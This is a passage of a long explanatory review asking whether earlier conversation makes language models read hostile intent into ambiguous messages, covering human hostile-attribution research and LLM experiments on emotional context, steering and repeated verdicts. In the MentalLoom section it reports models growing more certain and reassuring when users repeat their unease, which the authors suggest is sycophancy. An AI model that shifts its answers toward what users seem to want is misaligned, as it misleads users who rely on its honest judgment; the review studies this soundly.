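# Does earlier conversation change how language models judge intent in ambiguous inputs?

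## Hostile attribution in people, and what prior context is for a language model

Hostile attribution bias is a tendency to read hostile intent into behaviour that is ambiguous or harmless. For example, two strangers might start laughing just as someone walks past. They may be laughing at the passer-by or at a joke one of them told, and the passer-by can't tell which from the laughter alone. Some people assume mockery much more readily than others, and psychologists have measured that difference since about 1980.

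Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make similar judgments. A company may use one to decide whether a user's message is a threat, or whether odd activity on a network is an attack. Such a message or event is an ambiguous input if it could be read as either hostile or harmless, and a judgment about what someone meant by it is an intent attribution. The model often makes that judgment partway through a longer exchange, with other messages and its own earlier verdicts in its context. Does this earlier material change how the model reads the next ambiguous input, and if so, does it make a hostile reading more likely? There are four competing answers. Earlier conversation may make a model more likely to judge ambiguous inputs as hostile. A model may instead continue whatever pattern came before, hostile or friendly. Any shift may simply be a sensible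 use of evidence. Or training may have fixed the model's reading so firmly that context hardly changes it.

### Origins of the idea

The term comes from a 1980 paper by Nasby, Hayden and DePaulo. They showed photographs of people to aggressive boys aged 10 to 16 and found a subgroup who kept attributing hostile intent to the people pictured, even when the cues were ambiguous or benign. In the same year, Kenneth Dodge reported a similar pattern among schoolchildren in situations where another child's behaviour could have been accidental or intentional.

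Dodge, later with Nicki Crick, made the finding part of a model of social information processing, which divides a reaction to other people into six steps. The passer-by first takes in cues such as the laughter, where the strangers are looking, and perhaps a jolt of embarrassment. The second step is interpreting them. The passer-by then sets a goal, such as saving face or getting away, thinks of possible responses, chooses one, and acts. Hostile attribution belongs mainly to the second step, though problems at other steps can contribute to it. For example, someone who notices the laughter but misses the phone that both strangers are watching has less information for interpreting the scene.

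Dodge traced the bias to hostile schemas, which are general expectations about other people that a child forms through temperament and early experience, including abuse and rejection by peers. On this account, a person's experiences over many years affect how they interpret a stranger's behavior. A separate question is whether the last ten minutes can have the same effect, and only this question has a counterpart in a conversation with a model.

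### Measuring it

The usual test of hostile attribution presents short episodes in which something bad happens to one person and it is unclear whether another person meant it. For example, a child might watch a video in which a girl opens a door and knocks over another child's tower of toys. The experimenter asks whether the girl was trying to be mean, does the same for other episodes, and combines the answers into a score.

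Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007) introduced a widely used questionnaire for adults in *The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)*. They developed it for research on paranoia, where existing questionnaires measured whether people blamed others or circumstances for bad outcomes, but not whether people thought a threat was intended. They wrote 25 vignettes with negative outcomes, and 200 students rated each one from 1 ("accidental") to 7 ("intentional"), with 4 labelled "uncertain". The five vignettes with the highest average ratings (6.25 to 6.55) became the intentional scenarios, the five with the lowest (1.31 to 2.22) became the accidental ones, and the five nearest the midpoint (3.89 to 4.23) became the ambiguous ones. The final questionnaire includes a version of the laughter case, in which the reader passes some teenagers at a mall.

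However, an average near 4 could mean that every student answered "uncertain", or that half saw an accident and half saw a deliberate act, and the selection rule does not distinguish between the two.

Participants imagine each scenario happening to them and write down why the other person acted that way. They then rate whether the person did it on purpose (1 to 6), how angry it would make them (1 to 5) and how much they would blame the person (1 to 5), and write what they would do about it. Two trained raters score the written reason for hostility and the written response for aggression, each from 1 to 5. Among the 322 students who took the final version, the hostility score averaged 1.1 for accidental scenarios, 2.5 for ambiguous ones and 3.5 for intentional ones. Scores on the ambiguous scenarios had the most consistent relationship with paranoia, as one would expect if the bias affects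 judgments most when there are few cues to intent.

Trained people need a good deal of time to score the written answers. In *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025) used two language models to do the scoring, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's Flan-T5-Large, both well behind current systems. They had answers from 85 people with traumatic brain injury and 85 without. They used the answers from half of the participants, paired with human scores, for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), and the answers from the other half for testing.

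On the test half, the hostility scores from the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo correlated with the human scores at 0.93, and those from Flan-T5-Large at 0.87. Without fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.48. The two human raters correlated with each other at about 0.88. The researchers compared the models with the average of two raters, which is a steadier target than either rater alone, so the higher correlation does not make GPT-3.5-Turbo a better rater than a person. The model scores also reproduced a known group difference. On ambiguous scenarios, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the brain-injury group an average of 1.98 and the comparison group 1.68, almost exactly the human figures. The models did less well on a second set of answers, from undergraduates, where the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo reached a correlation of 0.75 on the ambiguous scenarios, compared with 0.87 between two human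 raters.

All of this tests models as scorers. The model received a person's explanation of the laughter, something like "they were making fun of me", and had to rate how hostile that explanation was. It could do so accurately regardless of how it would explain the laughter itself. The work by Lyu and colleagues shows that a language model can recognise a hostile attribution when someone else makes one, but it leaves open whether a model makes such attributions itself. To test that, an experimenter has to give the model the vignette and ask why the teenagers laughed, much as researchers have done with related tests of negative interpretation.

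### The link with aggression

Psychologists care about the bias largely because it is associated with aggressive behaviour. In 2002, Orobio de Castro and colleagues pooled the studies of children and put the link at d = 0.35, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. In *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with more than twice as many studies. Across 111 studies and 29,272 participants, they found a real but modest link of d = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39). At that size, a randomly chosen aggressive child has a higher hostile-attribution score than a randomly chosen non-aggressive child about 59 times in 100.

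It also varies a great deal, with differences between studies accounting for 69% of the variance in the results. This seems to be partly because experimenters staged the provocation in different ways. Hypothetical stories, whether children read, heard or watched them, gave values between 0.23 and 0.44, while live interactions with a real peer gave 1.33. Verhoef and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias appears when the situation engages children emotionally. They also point out that the 1.33 is based on three estimates from two studies, while nearly all the other estimates come from stories.

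Some researchers had suggested that aggressive children read hostility only into peers they have already had trouble with. Earlier trouble with the same person is informative context, meaning prior context that bears on the intent behind the item. If the suggestion were right, much of the "bias" might be children using what they know. Verhoef and colleagues found no difference according to who the provoker was, which favours a general disposition to see hostility. But only four estimates, from three studies, involved disliked peers, so the comparison had little chance of finding a difference.

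Both meta-analyses show that people differ in how they attribute intent, but neither can show that recent events change those attributions. Both excluded measurements taken after an experimental manipulation, because a manipulation would distort the link being measured. Evidence about the effect of recent events therefore has to come from experiments.

### What recent events do to people's judgments

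Hostile attribution varies within a person. Zajenkowska, Rogoza and colleagues (2021), in *Situational context influences the degree of hostile attributions made by individuals*, asked whether it is a stable trait or changes with the situation. They used data from 271 people with schizophrenia, 100 with autism spectrum disorder and 233 with neither diagnosis, and concluded that the situation matters in the clinical groups too. They use "context" to mean the scenario the participant is judging, not something that happened beforehand.

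A better match is an experiment in which something happens first and the participant then reacts to something else. *Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression* reports one with 85 college students. "Displaced" aggression is aggression that one source provokes and another receives, and a "trigger" is a second, usually minor, irritation that sets it off. Some students went through a provocation and some did not, and within each group some then met a trigger. The provocation worked, in that average self-rated anger rose from 1.05 to 3.58. The average hostile-attribution scores in *Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression* were these:

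| | No later trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier provocation | 9.77 | 10.76 |
| Earlier provocation | 11.44 | 21.10 |

The trigger alone added about one point and the provocation alone less than two, but together they added more than eleven. The provocation mattered mostly because it changed how students interpreted the later trigger, and a test of language models would look for the same pattern. The size of the effect is harder to believe. Among students who met the trigger, provoked and unprovoked students differed by more than two standard deviations, in groups of about 20 people. Effects that large in samples that small tend to shrink in replications.

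In *The Effect of Bystander Features on Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations*, male juvenile delinquents also had higher hostile-attribution scores under high provocation (3.92 on average) than under low provocation (2.24). But the researchers used that score to check that the provocation had worked. If the participants were judging the people who had just provoked them, the higher score may simply be accurate.

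That explanation looks weaker for social exclusion. The experiments in *It's the thought that counts* compared people who had experienced exclusion with people who had experienced acceptance and a control group. The excluded participants were more likely to complete word fragments with aggressive words and to rate another person's ambiguous actions as hostile. Similarly, the meta-analysis *Violent Media and Hostile Appraisals* found a positive correlation between exposure to violent media and hostile appraisals in experiments as well as in surveys and long-term studies.

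In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer published a famous result that later failed to replicate. They had people unscramble sets of four words into three-word sentences. "Hand break his nose", for instance, can become "break his nose" or "break his hand". For some participants 80% of the sentences were hostile, and for others 20%. Everyone then read about a man named Donald, who did ambiguous things such as insisting that a waitress replace dirty silverware, and rated his character. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about three points more hostile, on a scale from 0 to 10, than the other group did. Psychologists call this an assimilative effect, because the judgment moves toward the tone of what came before. In a contrast effect, the judgment moves away from it.

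The original experiment had 96 participants, four in each of 24 conditions. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the central comparison with 5,610 people across 22 research groups and found a difference of 0.08 points, compared with three in the original. Ratings of separate ambiguous behaviours differed by the same amount in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Wyer had noted beforehand that testing people in large lecture halls, instead of a quiet laboratory like his, might matter. So McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, ran the test in 29 laboratories and also let each one develop sentences and stories suited to its participants. The effect was d = 0.09 with the standard materials and d = 0.05 with the local ones, and neither was distinguishable from zero.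 Both projects measured how hostile a described person or act seemed, which is similar to attributing intent but not the same.

These experiments suggest that being wronged can change how people interpret someone else's behaviour, and that handling hostile words for a few minutes has almost no effect. The first finding is less certain because the provocation studies have not yet been repeated on a comparably large scale. Priming also seemed to have a larger effect before its large replications, when a 2004 meta-analysis put its effect on social judgments at d = 0.35.

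Words that a person unscrambled a minute ago may or may not still be active in their mind when they judge Donald, but a language model computes its answer from an input that includes the earlier words. It would therefore be a mistake to predict from the results in people that hostile conversation won't affect a language model's judgments.

### What a language model has in front of it

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

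A chat uses the same procedure, with labels that show who wrote each part. The developer usually writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions at the start, which might tell the model to review messages for a school and flag threats. The user and the model then take turns writing messages. Before each new reply, the software joins the system prompt and all the messages so far into one long sequence, and the model computes its reply from the whole sequence. If the model writes out reasoning before it answers, that reasoning becomes part of the sequence too.

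Prior context is everything in that sequence before the item the model must judge, including the model's own earlier answers. If a model has labelled nineteen messages in a row as threats, it processes those labels as text, along with the messages, when it judges the twentieth. In an ordinary chat, the model has no separate record of having produced the labels. An experimenter can therefore insert labels the model never gave and see how they affect its next judgment, which can't be done as cleanly with a human moderator.

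A conversation does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into probabilities. An earlier chat has no influence on a new one unless the software copies something across, as products with a "memory" feature do. The same model can therefore judge the same item both with and without earlier conversation. The comparison condition is a fresh context, in which the model judges the item with no earlier turns. The system prompt and the wording of the question are still present and may also affect the answer. Psychologists cannot return a provoked student to an unprovoked state, so the experiment with the 85 students had to compare separate groups and assume the groups were alike.

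The quantity of interest is the context shift, the difference between a model's judgments of the same item with and without a given prior context. If x is the item and c the prior context, and the model must answer "hostile" or "harmless", then

context shift = P(hostile | c, x) − P(hostile | x)

where P(hostile | c, x) is the probability that the model gives to "hostile" when it has both c and x in front of it. Take the message "I know where you park." It could be a threat, or a colleague offering to leave a parcel by the car. Say that a model gives "hostile" a probability of 0.30 in a fresh context and 0.45 after ten turns of quarrelling (the numbers are invented). The shift is +0.15.

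The verdicts alone would not show this shift. Developers often set a model to return its most probable answer every time, a setting called temperature 0, which Lyu and colleagues used for GPT-3.5-Turbo. At that setting the model answers "harmless" in both cases. A shift from 0.48 to 0.52 would flip the verdict, although it is less than a third as large. If a provider does not reveal the probabilities, an experimenter can estimate them by letting the software choose answers at random in proportion to their probability, asking the question many times and counting the answers. Models that reason before they answer also need repeated runs, because their reasoning may lead to a different answer each time. The probabilities also show whether a single judge is unsure about an item or different judges are sure of opposite readings, which an average over students cannot distinguish.

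The part of a positive context shift that the context justifies is a warranted update, and only the excess resembles hostile attribution bias. A careful human moderator would also raise the estimate of hostile intent if the ten turns contained an earlier threat from the person who wrote about the parking space, but hardly any shift is warranted if the turns come from strangers arguing about football. A count of "hostile" answers alone cannot show whether a shift is warranted, because the count can rise when a model gets worse at telling hostile items from harmless ones (lower sensitivity) and also when it requires less evidence before it answers "hostile" (a lower criterion).

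## The view that earlier conversation makes models read more hostility

In the experiment with 85 students, an earlier provocation made a later, minor irritation look much more hostile. According to the first of the four views, a hostile or frightening conversation similarly makes a language model more likely to judge the next ambiguous input as hostile, even if the two are unrelated.

The argument for this view is that models learn in training to predict text people wrote, and people write differently when they are frightened or angry. If a character in a novel has just had a threatening phone call and then hears footsteps behind her, the next sentence is more likely to mention a pursuer than a neighbour walking home. Someone who has complained about his colleagues for three paragraphs will probably describe the next colleague's silence as a snub. A model has to learn this pattern to predict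 such text well, so when ten turns of quarrelling are followed by "I know where you park," it should lean towards reading the line as a threat. The model could do this without feeling fear or anger itself.

If this view is right, distressing or threatening context should make models read more hostility into an ambiguous input than is warranted, even when the context carries no information about that input.

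### The nearest thing to a direct test

A direct test would give a model a validated measure of hostile attribution, such as the scenarios in the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, once after a hostile conversation and once after a neutral one. Searches of the preprint literature found no such study, but one may exist, because they did not cover every journal or specifically target versions with images. In those searches, the questionnaire appeared only in the scoring work by Lyu and colleagues.

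The closest substitute comes from *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces MentalLoom, a set of 604 short first-person accounts in which someone behaves ambiguously towards the narrator. In one, the narrator shares good news with friends. Sarah replies in a flat voice that the narrator should be proud, then turns back to her drink. She could be jealous, tired, or pleased and bad at showing it. Two language models wrote the accounts under a rule that the behaviour had to support both a friendly or harmless reading and a negative reading of the person's attitude to the narrator. For each of the 705 planned episodes, a third model chose the better of two versions or rejected both, and it rejected both for 101 episodes.

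Eight models then received each account on its own, after a disclosure of depression, and after a disclosure of social anxiety. The disclosures draw on symptoms from standard clinical questionnaires. A narrator with depression might mention getting little enjoyment from things, sleeping badly and feeling drained, while a narrator with social anxiety might mention unease around people in authority, avoiding strangers and blushing. The disclosure is the opening paragraph of the message that contains the account and the question, so it is prior context but not an earlier turn of conversation. It contains no threat, insult or quarrel. MentalLoom therefore tests whether a user's distress changes the model's explanations, which is only part of what the view claims.

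The first request asked the model to list as many distinct, plausible explanations of the other person's behaviour as it could. Another language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then labelled each explanation. Pooled over the eight models, the shares in the first reply were these:

| Share of explanations | No disclosure | Depression | Social anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative overall | 30.5% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
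| Positive overall | 17.6% | 16.9% | 18.4% |
| Negative towards the narrator | 9.7% | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Positive towards the narrator | 18.2% | 20.7% | 21.3% |

The first row seems to support the view. After the depression disclosure, negative explanations became more common in all eight models, with increases ranging from 3.5 percentage points (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 16.5 (Qwen3-8B). After the social anxiety disclosure, they became more common in six models and less common in two.

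But "negative" is a very broad label here. It covers any explanation that includes distress, fear, resentment, hostility, an unfavourable judgment or bad circumstances, whoever they concern. "She felt overwhelmed" counts as negative, and so does "She was stressed but wanted to help you", even though it is a kind explanation. A model could therefore raise the figure in the first row without treating Sarah as hostile, by suggesting that she is exhausted or has troubles of her own.

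The third row is much closer to hostile attribution. It counts explanations in which the other person rejects, blames, dismisses, dislikes or is hostile to the narrator. This is still broader than hostile intent, since it includes a friend who merely finds the narrator dull, but it excludes friends who are tired or overwhelmed. Pooled across models, the disclosures lowered the share slightly. Under both disclosures, it fell in five models and rose in three (Llama-3.3-70B and both Mistral models). The largest fall was from 13.6% to 9.0%, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after the social anxiety disclosure, and the largest rise was from 16.7% to 18.2%, in Llama-3.3-70B after the depression disclosure. Fong and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so a half-point change in either direction is weak evidence. The result does count against a large, general rise in hostile readings.

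The social anxiety figures are especially hard to reconcile with the view. People with social anxiety tend to interpret ambiguous social situations negatively, and they presumably often write about fears that others dislike them. If a model simply continued in keeping with the disclosure, "Sarah doesn't like you" should have become more common. It became slightly less common, and reassuring explanations became more common.

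However, the share of hostile items in a model's list of possible readings does not measure the probability the model would give to a hostile reading if it had to choose one. A model might list "Sarah is annoyed with you" under all three conditions but give it a much higher probability in one of them.

#### What happened over four turns

Fong and colleagues continued each conversation for three more turns without adding any facts about the episode. In each follow-up, the narrator asked what the model thought explained the behaviour and said that a few sentences would do. The narrator also expressed unease, first about replaying the episode, then about still feeling unsettled, and finally about needing a clear answer to stop thinking about it. The table gives the averages over the eight models for conversations with no disclosure at the start.

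| Share of explanations | First reply | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as likely | 1.6% | 44.6% | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| Stated with high certainty | 4.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Negative towards the narrator | 9.7% | 6.2% | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| Positive towards the narrator | 18.2% | 33.6% | 29.9% | 37.3% |

The models expressed more certainty at the end than at the beginning, although they had learned nothing new about the episode. Nearly all of the change was from "possible" to "likely", and it happened at the second reply, when the request changed. Models asked to list possible explanations naturally present them as possibilities, whereas asking a model what it thinks encourages it to pick one. Certainty did not rise steadily with each turn. Between the second and fourth replies, when the question stayed the same, the share of "likely" explanations fell. The share with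 high certainty rose from 1.9% to 4.9%, mostly because of two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Nemotron-3-Super.

The researchers also made a fairer comparison, keeping the wording fixed, by giving the models the final request with no dialogue before it. Answers given after dialogue expressed more certainty, were more positive and less negative towards the narrator, and more often acknowledged the narrator's feelings. This is a context shift in the strict sense, and it is away from hostility. The comparison can't separate the effect of the user's unease from that of the model's own earlier explanations, which were also in the context.

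One figure in the second table does fit the view. When the narrator reported still feeling unsettled, readings aimed against the narrator almost doubled, from 6.2% to 12.2%. In Phi-4 they rose from 2.8% to 16.0%, and in Llama-3.3-70B from 12.9% to 24.0%. The question was the same as in the previous turn, so a change of task can't explain the increase. But the share fell back to 6.5% in the next reply, when the narrator sounded more desperate, which should not have happened if distress produced hostile readings. The increase was also smaller when the conversation had opened with a disclosure, from 5.0% to 6.5% after depression and from 4.9% to 5.1% after social anxiety. The increase may have come from some models offering a new explanation when asked the same question a second time.

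To combine direction and confidence, the researchers also calculated what they call certainty-weighted interpretive valence:

CWIV = (1/N) × Σ vᵢcᵢ

N is the number of explanations in a reply. For each explanation, v is +1 if it is positive towards the narrator, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is negative, and c is 1/3 if it is presented as possible, 2/3 if likely and 1 if highly certain. A reply with a likely friendly explanation, a possible hostile one and a possible neutral one scores (2/3 − 1/3 + 0)/3, or about 11%. From the first reply to the fourth, the average score rose from 3.8% to 17.7% without a disclosure, from 4.9% to 20.0% with a disclosure of depression, and from 5.2% to 23.4% with a disclosure of social anxiety. By the fourth reply, the average was positive for every model in every condition.

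Fong and colleagues suggest that the models treated repeated questions as a sign that the user was dissatisfied with uncertainty, and responded with reassurance or a firmer answer. That would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The result might be very different for a user who wanted confirmation that Sarah had been cruel, but MentalLoom does not include such a user.

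#### The model that did the grading

All these percentages depend on GLM-5.3-Flash, which graded each reply once. Two psychologists checked a sample of 40 replies per disclosure condition. Their category labels agreed with the model's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but the check would not detect an error of half a percentage point.

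The grader also received the preceding conversation, including any disclosure, along with the reply it had to label. If context changes how language models judge ambiguous text, it may have changed how the grader judged borderline explanations. For example, the grader might be more likely to label "she was being careful around you" as kind just after processing a disclosure of depression. Some of the difference between conditions could then come from the grader rather than the eight models. The grader was instructed to use the context only to understand the reply, and having human graders label the replies without seeing the disclosures could show whether the context affected its labels. Another limitation is that all eight models are open-weight systems well behind the strongest current ones.

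### Whose emotion is it?

In MentalLoom, the user was distressed and the model replied as an assistant. Human text shows many frightened people, but it also shows friends and counsellors answering them, often by saying that the other person probably meant no harm. The argument from training therefore predicts hostile readings most clearly when the model writes as the frightened or angry person, which some experiments deliberately have it do.

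*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak et al., 2025) tested ways of making a model express a chosen emotion. Its benchmark, PsySET, includes a task in which the model completes ambiguous situations. Some come from a test psychologists use to measure negative interpretation in people with low mood, and 60 are new. For example, a text message arrives late at night from an unknown number, or a dog runs across a park towards you with its owner nowhere in sight.

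The researchers induced emotions in four ways, none of which involved an earlier conversation. The simplest was to tell the model to pretend to be a human experiencing the emotion. They also tried adding a few statements typical of the emotion, fine-tuning the model on emotional text, and "vector injection", which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations while it writes.

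The sample completions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed greatly with the induced emotion. Without one, the completion already expressed wariness of the dog and mentioned "stories about loose dogs attacking people". With induced joy, the dog was adorable and the narrator wanted to hug it. With induced fear, the narrator noticed its sharp teeth and tried to get away. In another item, Carlos notices Dana whispering. Without an induced emotion, he was curious and slightly concerned. With a small amount of induced sadness, he wondered whether he was being left out of something important, much as a rejected child might on seeing other children whisper.

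The scores are harder to interpret because they pool the ambiguous situations with two other tasks, in which the model described its current feelings or an invented memory. Banayeeanzade and colleagues give no separate score for the ambiguous situations. Another language model labelled the emotion in each answer, and the score is how often that label matched the induced emotion. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the match was 75% with a plain instruction and 87% with examples and stronger wording. Vector injection into two middle layers gave 75%, and the best fine-tuning method gave 74%. With examples and strong wording, three other models scored between 89% and 94%, though a different model graded their answers.

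A completion can also match the assigned emotion without attributing hostile intent to anyone. In the angry completion about the late-night text message, the narrator is furious at the interruption, which follows an argument with a sister, but never suggests that the sender meant harm. An annoyed reply to a wrong number would also count as a success for anger. And because the model was told to behave like an angry human, an angry completion partly reflects following that instruction. PsySET shows that an assigned emotion can change how a model develops an ambiguous scene, but it doesn't measure whether the model becomes more likely to attribute hostile intent.

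A side result from the same work suggests that some human effects of anger may not carry over to models. In people, anger can increase automatic prejudice against members of other groups. The researchers expected induced anger to worsen the model's scores on tests of stereotyping and bias, but it had little effect, while induced joy worsened several scores. Anger did increase toxic language in the model's own writing, but this doesn't measure how the model judges others.

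#### Earlier experiments with fear and anxiety

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested emotional priming on older chatbots in *Risk and prosocial behavioural cues elicit human-like response patterns from AI chatbots*. They asked ChatGPT to imagine meeting a snake in the backyard, or an old friend in the street, and then asked it about investments. GPT-4 chose less risk after the snake (1.56 on average) than in the control condition (2.08). GPT-3.5's average fell by about the same amount, from 1.67 to 1.06. In a second experiment, chats about anxiety-inducing films reduced the amount GPT-4 would give to a sick friend from 31,000 to 21,333, while the amount GPT-3.5 would give did not change significantly.

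These primes are more like an earlier conversation than PsySET's instructions are, and the models' later decisions were about a different subject. The researchers' proposed explanation is also similar to the argument from training. They suggest that models learn from emotional text and that emotional cues then influence what they generate. But choosing a safe investment or giving less money is not an interpretation of someone's behaviour, so a model could become more cautious after the snake prime without becoming more suspicious of Sarah.

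The statistics also make the evidence look broader than it is. The researchers treated each chat as a separate participant and ran 144 chats with each model in the first experiment. Repeating one snake prompt many times gives a precise estimate of that prompt's effect, but it doesn't show that other frightening prompts have the same effect. The researchers also note that they tested only one instance of each kind of decision. When they gave the same tasks to people, fear made people choose less risk, as it did the chatbots, but anxiety did not change their donations. GPT-4's response to anxiety therefore matched a familiar idea about anxious people, but not how people behaved in this experiment.

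The newer paper *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker effects from emotional wording in the user's message. The researchers put one emotional sentence, such as "I am absolutely furious about this situation!", before each question in six standard tests, covering subjects from school mathematics to medicine and everyday social reasoning. Accuracy usually changed very little. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.97% without an emotional sentence, 94.77% with an angry one and 95.07% with a fearful one. In a separate experiment with medical questions, replacing "I am angry" with "I am extremely angry" made only a small further difference. Emotional sentences written by people gave much the same results as those written by a language model.

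The widest variation came in SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about people's motives and reactions. The same emotion raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's, and no emotion had a consistent effect. Emotional wording may therefore matter more when the task involves other people, but the variation doesn't show a general shift towards suspicion. Accuracy is also a poor measure of such a shift, because every SocialIQA question has a correct answer and hostile attribution matters most when there isn't one. A model could keep the same accuracy on clear cases while needing less evidence to call an unclear message hostile. The experiment also used single messages, and the researchers expect that longer conversations might produce different effects.

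These experiments suggest that the effect of emotional context depends on whose emotion it describes. Models changed their output noticeably when researchers told them to be angry or to imagine facing a snake. When the user expressed an emotion, accuracy hardly changed, and in MentalLoom the readings aimed at the narrator became slightly kinder. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different models, tasks and measures, but it makes the simple view that any distressing context produces more hostile readings hard to defend. A hostile conversation could resemble either kind of context. A user who insults the model for ten turns makes it the target, while a model that reviews a quarrel between two strangers is a bystander.

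### Threat and hostility inside the model

Studies of models' internal activations suggest a possible mechanism. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Researchers can find the average difference between the activations for two kinds of text and treat it as a direction. The further a new text's activations lie along that direction, the more the text resembles the first kind. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations while the model writes and see whether its behaviour changes. This is called steering, and vector injection in PsySET is an example.

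The mechanism first requires models to register that a text is distressing even when it doesn't name an emotion. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this with 96 short vignettes that a clinical psychologist wrote without emotion words. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate and a small urn beside a photograph. Keeman trained simple classifiers on the activations of six small models, and the classifiers scored every emotional vignette higher than every one of 96 neutral vignettes. Identifying the particular emotion was harder, and performance on that task was 1 to 7% lower than on texts that used words such as "devastated".

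Keeman also copied activations from one emotional text into the processing of another. This improved classification of the second text's emotion, whatever emotion the first expressed, as if a general signal that something important was happening had carried over. The result is relevant to the view because such a signal could in principle spread from a frightening conversation to an unrelated message. But Keeman transferred the activations artificially, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal spreads during an ordinary conversation, or that it makes an ambiguous message look more hostile.

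In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied whether perceived threat leads to hostility. They used models from the Mistral family to simulate a town of 25 characters in two groups. The software repeatedly inserted statements into the characters' context saying either that they felt threatened, such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", or that they felt no threat. Some threats were to safety and resources (which the researchers call realistic) and others to values and traditions (symbolic).

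To find a direction for hostility, the researchers took 20 encounters between members of the two groups and instructed the model to respond with hostility in one version and without it in the other. They used the average difference in activations between the two versions as the direction. They then tested it on 20 new encounters, with raters scoring the hostility of the model's responses from 1 to 5. The average score was 1.63 without steering. Adding the direction raised it to 4.44, and subtracting the direction lowered it to 1.40.

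The threat statements also produced activations further along the hostility direction than the no-threat statements did. The differences were very large, about 3.9 to 6.4 standard deviations. This is the strongest internal evidence that threatening context could push a model towards hostility.

However, hostility rose much less when the researchers steered the model with directions taken from the threat statements themselves. It rose by 0.55 standard deviations for realistic threat and 0.78 for symbolic threat, compared with 5.2 for the hostility direction. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest that the threat directions carry over details from the original statements, which interfere with the new scene. That may be right, but it leaves open how much of a threatening conversation's effect depends on the hostility direction. A stricter test would keep the threat statement in the context, subtract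 the hostility direction, and check whether the hostile behaviour disappears.

The simulated town offers some evidence on whether hostile talk leads to more hostility. Characters who received threat statements acted with more hostility, and threats to safety and resources had a stronger effect than threats to values. But hateful language in one hour did not predict more hateful language or more hostile actions in the next. Hostile actions peaked early and then tended to decline, even though the threat statements continued. Favouritism towards a character's own group did persist, and it predicted hostile actions. If hostile words in the context were enough to produce growing hostility, the town should have become steadily more hostile.

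The choice of model also matters. Abdurahman and colleagues wanted to study hostility that popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress, so they used Mistral models. A chatbot trained to give calm replies might detect the same threat but respond quite differently.

The most serious gap is that all of this evidence concerns the model's own hostile conduct. The characters did not have to work out whether Group B meant harm, because the inserted statements already described them as feeling threatened by it. The hostility direction likewise came from the model's hostile responses, and raters judged how aggressively the model behaved, not what it thought the other person intended. Verhoef and colleagues found a modest link in children between aggressive behaviour and seeing hostile intent, so aggressive behaviour is a weak guide to how someone interprets an ambiguous act.

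To test whether the mechanism supports the view, researchers would have to steer a model along the hostility direction while it judges a message like "I know where you park", and measure the probability it gives to "hostile". That probability might rise, or the model might write a much ruder reply but still judge the message harmless.

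## The view that models follow whatever pattern came before

According to this view, a model continues whatever pattern its context contains. A run of threatening messages would make it more suspicious only because it is continuing a hostile pattern. Nineteen verdicts of "threat" would make a twentieth more likely, and the same would be true of "harmless" verdicts.

Like the argument for the hostility view, the argument for this one starts from training. Much of the text that models learn from is repetitive. Tables, forms and answer keys contain many entries in the same format, and the earlier entries often help predict the next. Developers use this when they put a few solved examples in a prompt to show a model what they want. A model's own earlier verdicts look a lot like solved examples, so the model may continue the pattern even though nobody chose them as examples.

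If this view is right, a friendly history should shift judgments roughly as far as a hostile one, but in the opposite direction. The effect should also appear in tasks unrelated to hostility, such as deciding whether a meal is healthy.

### Runs of "yes" and "no"

The largest test of this idea is Temkit's *AMEL* (2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments". The June 2026 version covers 84,088 calls to twelve models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered three yes/no questions: whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each question had 21 test items, seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline.

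Each model judged each item ten times in a fresh context and ten times after each kind of history. A history was 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers about other items of the same type. The answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were accurate, so a mostly-"no" history contained mostly bad items. AMEL's three questions measure approval rather than intent, since a comment, for example, can be inappropriate without any hostile aim.

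Temkit calculates a bias score for each item:

bias score = P(r | history, x) − P(r | x)

Here x is the item and r is the more common answer in the history, "no" after a mostly-"no" history and "yes" after a mostly-"yes" one. After a balanced history, Temkit uses "no" as r. Each probability is the share of the ten runs that gave that answer. The score is a context shift, except that the answer it counts depends on the history. It is positive if the model moved towards r and negative if it moved away.

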